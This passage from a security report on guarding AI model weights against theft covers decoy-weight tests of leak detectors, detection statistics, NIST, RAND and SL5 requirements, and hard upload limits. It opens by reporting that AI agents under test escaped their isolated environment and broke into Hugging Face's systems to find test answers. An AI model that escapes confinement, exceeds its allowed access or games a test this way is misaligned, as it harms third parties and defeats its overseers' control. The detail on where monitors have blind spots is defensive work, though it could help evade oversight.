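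The best recent evidence on response times concerns an escape by AI agents and not a theft of weights. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
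| 5 July | An outage triggered another alert; responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal software server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls to internal systems |
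| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

The alert that began OpenAI's response came 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face a day later. A steady 17 megabits per second would be enough to send the 2 TB model in 11 days.

The alert of 19 July came from the agents' actions inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI doesn't attribute it to the content or volume of outgoing data. Credentials that responders found in an outside storage account revealed the link to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. As at Equifax and Google, there is no sign that a rule for recognising outgoing data revealed the breach. We can't infer much from this about how well such a rule would detect weights, since the agents weren't sending any.

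The delay in responding is more instructive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access as early as late May. A written rule might have corrected the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which a better detector would not have done. Such a rule could stop any isolated job as soon as it makes an unapproved outside connection and require a named person to approve a restart.

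### A test with decoy weights

Published product tests reveal almost nothing about weights, so a developer has to test its own system. It can do this safely with a decoy checkpoint, a set of files that look like a model but contain random numbers:

1. Draw the numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, store them in bf16, and save them as 5 GB safetensors shards with invented tensor names. The headers and byte patterns will resemble those of real weights, but the files are worthless to anyone who obtains them.
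2. Register the fingerprints of half the shards. These test whether the system can match a known model, and the unregistered shards test whether it can recognise weights it has never seen.
3. Open an outside storage account that the company controls but the system treats as unapproved. Obtain written permission for the test and tell a few managers the schedule, but not the analysts on duty.
4. Have authorised testers send shards over every permitted path in readable, compressed and encrypted form. Mix in harmless files of the same size, such as photo archives and scientific datasets.
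5. Compare the system's logs with the testers' own record of what they sent and when.
6. Delete the outside copies, remove the decoy's fingerprints and close the account.

The test includes harmless files because a system that flagged every 5 GB upload would otherwise get a perfect score. The testers also need to send approved kinds of traffic to approved destinations, such as the backup service, because exemptions tend to accumulate there.

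For each shard, the testers should record whether the system detected it, how long the alert took, when an analyst opened it, and how many bytes had left by the time the transfer stopped. They should separate files that the software inspected and missed from files that it never inspected. An inspected file that slips through calls for a better detector, while an uninspected one may need only a higher size limit or a narrower exemption. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

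| Path and form | Result | Time to alert | Sent before the transfer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, readable | Recognised from the header and held | 1 second | 0 GB |
| Browser, compressed | Scan timed out; file let through | None | 5 GB |
| Browser, encrypted | Held as opaque | 3 seconds | 0 GB |
| Backup service, readable | Not inspected because of an exemption | None | 5 GB |
| Copy between cloud accounts, readable | Alert from the provider's log | 12 minutes | 5 GB |

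For an encrypted shard, success means that the software applied the company's policy for opaque data.

A test with single shards does not cover slow leaks or data hidden in model responses. To test for slow leaks, the testers would have to send decoy data for weeks at a rate such as the 67 GB a day in the earlier example. The replay check needs its own test, in which a server returns some deliberately altered responses.

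### What 60 tests can establish

Suppose the system misses a share *p* of the decoys and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in 60 trials is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If the true miss rate *p* were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 trials would be about 4.6%. A developer that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit when there are no misses. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a miss. If one of the 60 decoys gets through, the upper limit rises from about 5% to 7.7%.

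The main weakness of repeated test uploads is that they may not be independent. Sixty uploads of the same shard from the same laptop in one afternoon provide little more evidence than one upload, so testers should vary the machine, account, time of day and file.

The result is also an average over the mix of tests. Five paths and three forms make 15 combinations, so 60 trials test each one four times. If the system detects all four transfers for a combination, that establishes only that its miss rate there is below about 53%. Thieves don't choose combinations at random, and one who knows the system will choose the combination it detects least reliably.

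Many failures in this kind of system happen every time under the same conditions, so a single trial reveals them. For example, a product may be unable to open a format, or may skip every file above 100 MB. Repeated trials are mainly useful for intermittent faults, such as scans that time out when the proxy is busy. A sensible plan is to test every combination a few times and then use most of the remaining trials on paths where timing or load matters.

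Test results also become outdated when the system changes. A small decoy sent over each path every day would reveal a lapsed certificate or a careless exemption within a day, and the full test could be repeated after every major update. Frequent tests also give analysts some true alerts among the thousands of false ones, which may help keep them from assuming that every alert is false.

### What NIST, RAND and the SL5 draft require

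SP 800-53's control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without authorisation and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency the organisation chooses, so a company could comply with one test a year. NIST's discussion of the control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, covers both deliberate and accidental leaks. It lists DLP tools, traffic profiles, penetration tests and monitoring for hidden data among the possible techniques, but it sets no detection rate or number of trials.

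Many organisations that follow SP 800-53 may not have to apply this control. NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, and the online listing myctrl.tools shows SC-7(10) in none of them. But ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists it in the high baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. To make the requirement meaningful, a developer has to choose the test frequency and a pass mark itself.

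RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights according to the attackers they protect against. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a priority target of a state. She guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but that guess is now well over a year old.

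RAND based the levels on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and on published evidence. It assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, and notes that developers have to keep most models available online, which limits how far they can isolate those models.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) covers the highest security level. It is meant to withstand attacks comparable to those of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. For SC-7(10), it relies mainly on hardware that limits how fast data can leave the isolated networks holding the weights. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft adds monitoring, byte accounting and checks for hidden data, but describes the hardware limit as the "hard cap"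 that still applies if detection fails. It repeats NIST's requirement for tests without setting a frequency.

The draft's main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network. If that isn't true, the developer needs other controls.

### Hard limits and inspection together

A hard limit raises no false alerts, because it doesn't depend on recognising the data. Suppose the developer wants a theft of the 2 TB model to take at least two years. The limit is

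2,000 GB ÷ 730 days ≈ 2.7 GB a day

or about 250 kilobits per second. Such a limit is easy to test, because a tester only has to send decoy data as fast as possible and read the counters. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt proposes several separate counters, attached to the fibre by physical splitters and perhaps built from different hardware, along with cables that physically cannot carry data faster.

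How hard the limit is to meet depends on what the network is for. The SL5 draft prohibits all external connections, so a network that follows it has no public customers and can reduce its remaining output further, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses. The example developer sends out 500 GB a day, which is more than 180 times the limit.

Greenblatt proposes compressing the responses with the help of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. He thought 0.1 bits per token was plausible in an optimistic case, though he described himself as radically uncertain. At that rate, the developer's 100 billion daily tokens would take up 1.25 GB, well within the limit. At the 3 bits per token used in the earlier perplexity example, they would take up 37.5 GB, about 14 times the limit. Whether a large public service can operate under a hard limit therefore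 depends heavily on a compression rate that nobody appears to have demonstrated at this scale.

Anyone setting a limit also has to account for smaller copies of the model. At 2.7 GB a day, an intruder could copy out the 0.5 TB version in about six months. Greenblatt suggests making slow theft harder by regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's output, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together without extra work. He concedes that an intruder could run the model inside the data centre without stealing it.

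Inspection is still needed for whatever the limited connection doesn't cover, such as an engineer's laptop that already holds a shard. Some research secrets, like encryption keys, are also too small for a byte limit to stop. Thiergart points out that an important algorithmic idea may fit in a few lines of code.

Inspection and limits also strengthen each other, since a limit gives a weak detector more time. Suppose monitoring has only a 1% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. Against a theft that takes 27 minutes, it is almost useless. Over the 730 days that the limit imposes, the chance of never noticing would be

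0.99⁷³⁰ ≈ 0.07%

if each day were an independent chance. It wouldn't be, because a detector that cannot read the intruder's data today probably can't read it tomorrow. If there is a 20% chance that the intruder has found a permanent blind spot, the chance of catching the theft is closer to 80%, however long it takes. A developer with a hard limit should therefore use some of the time it gains to change and retest its detectors, since running the same ones for two years would leave the same blind spot open.
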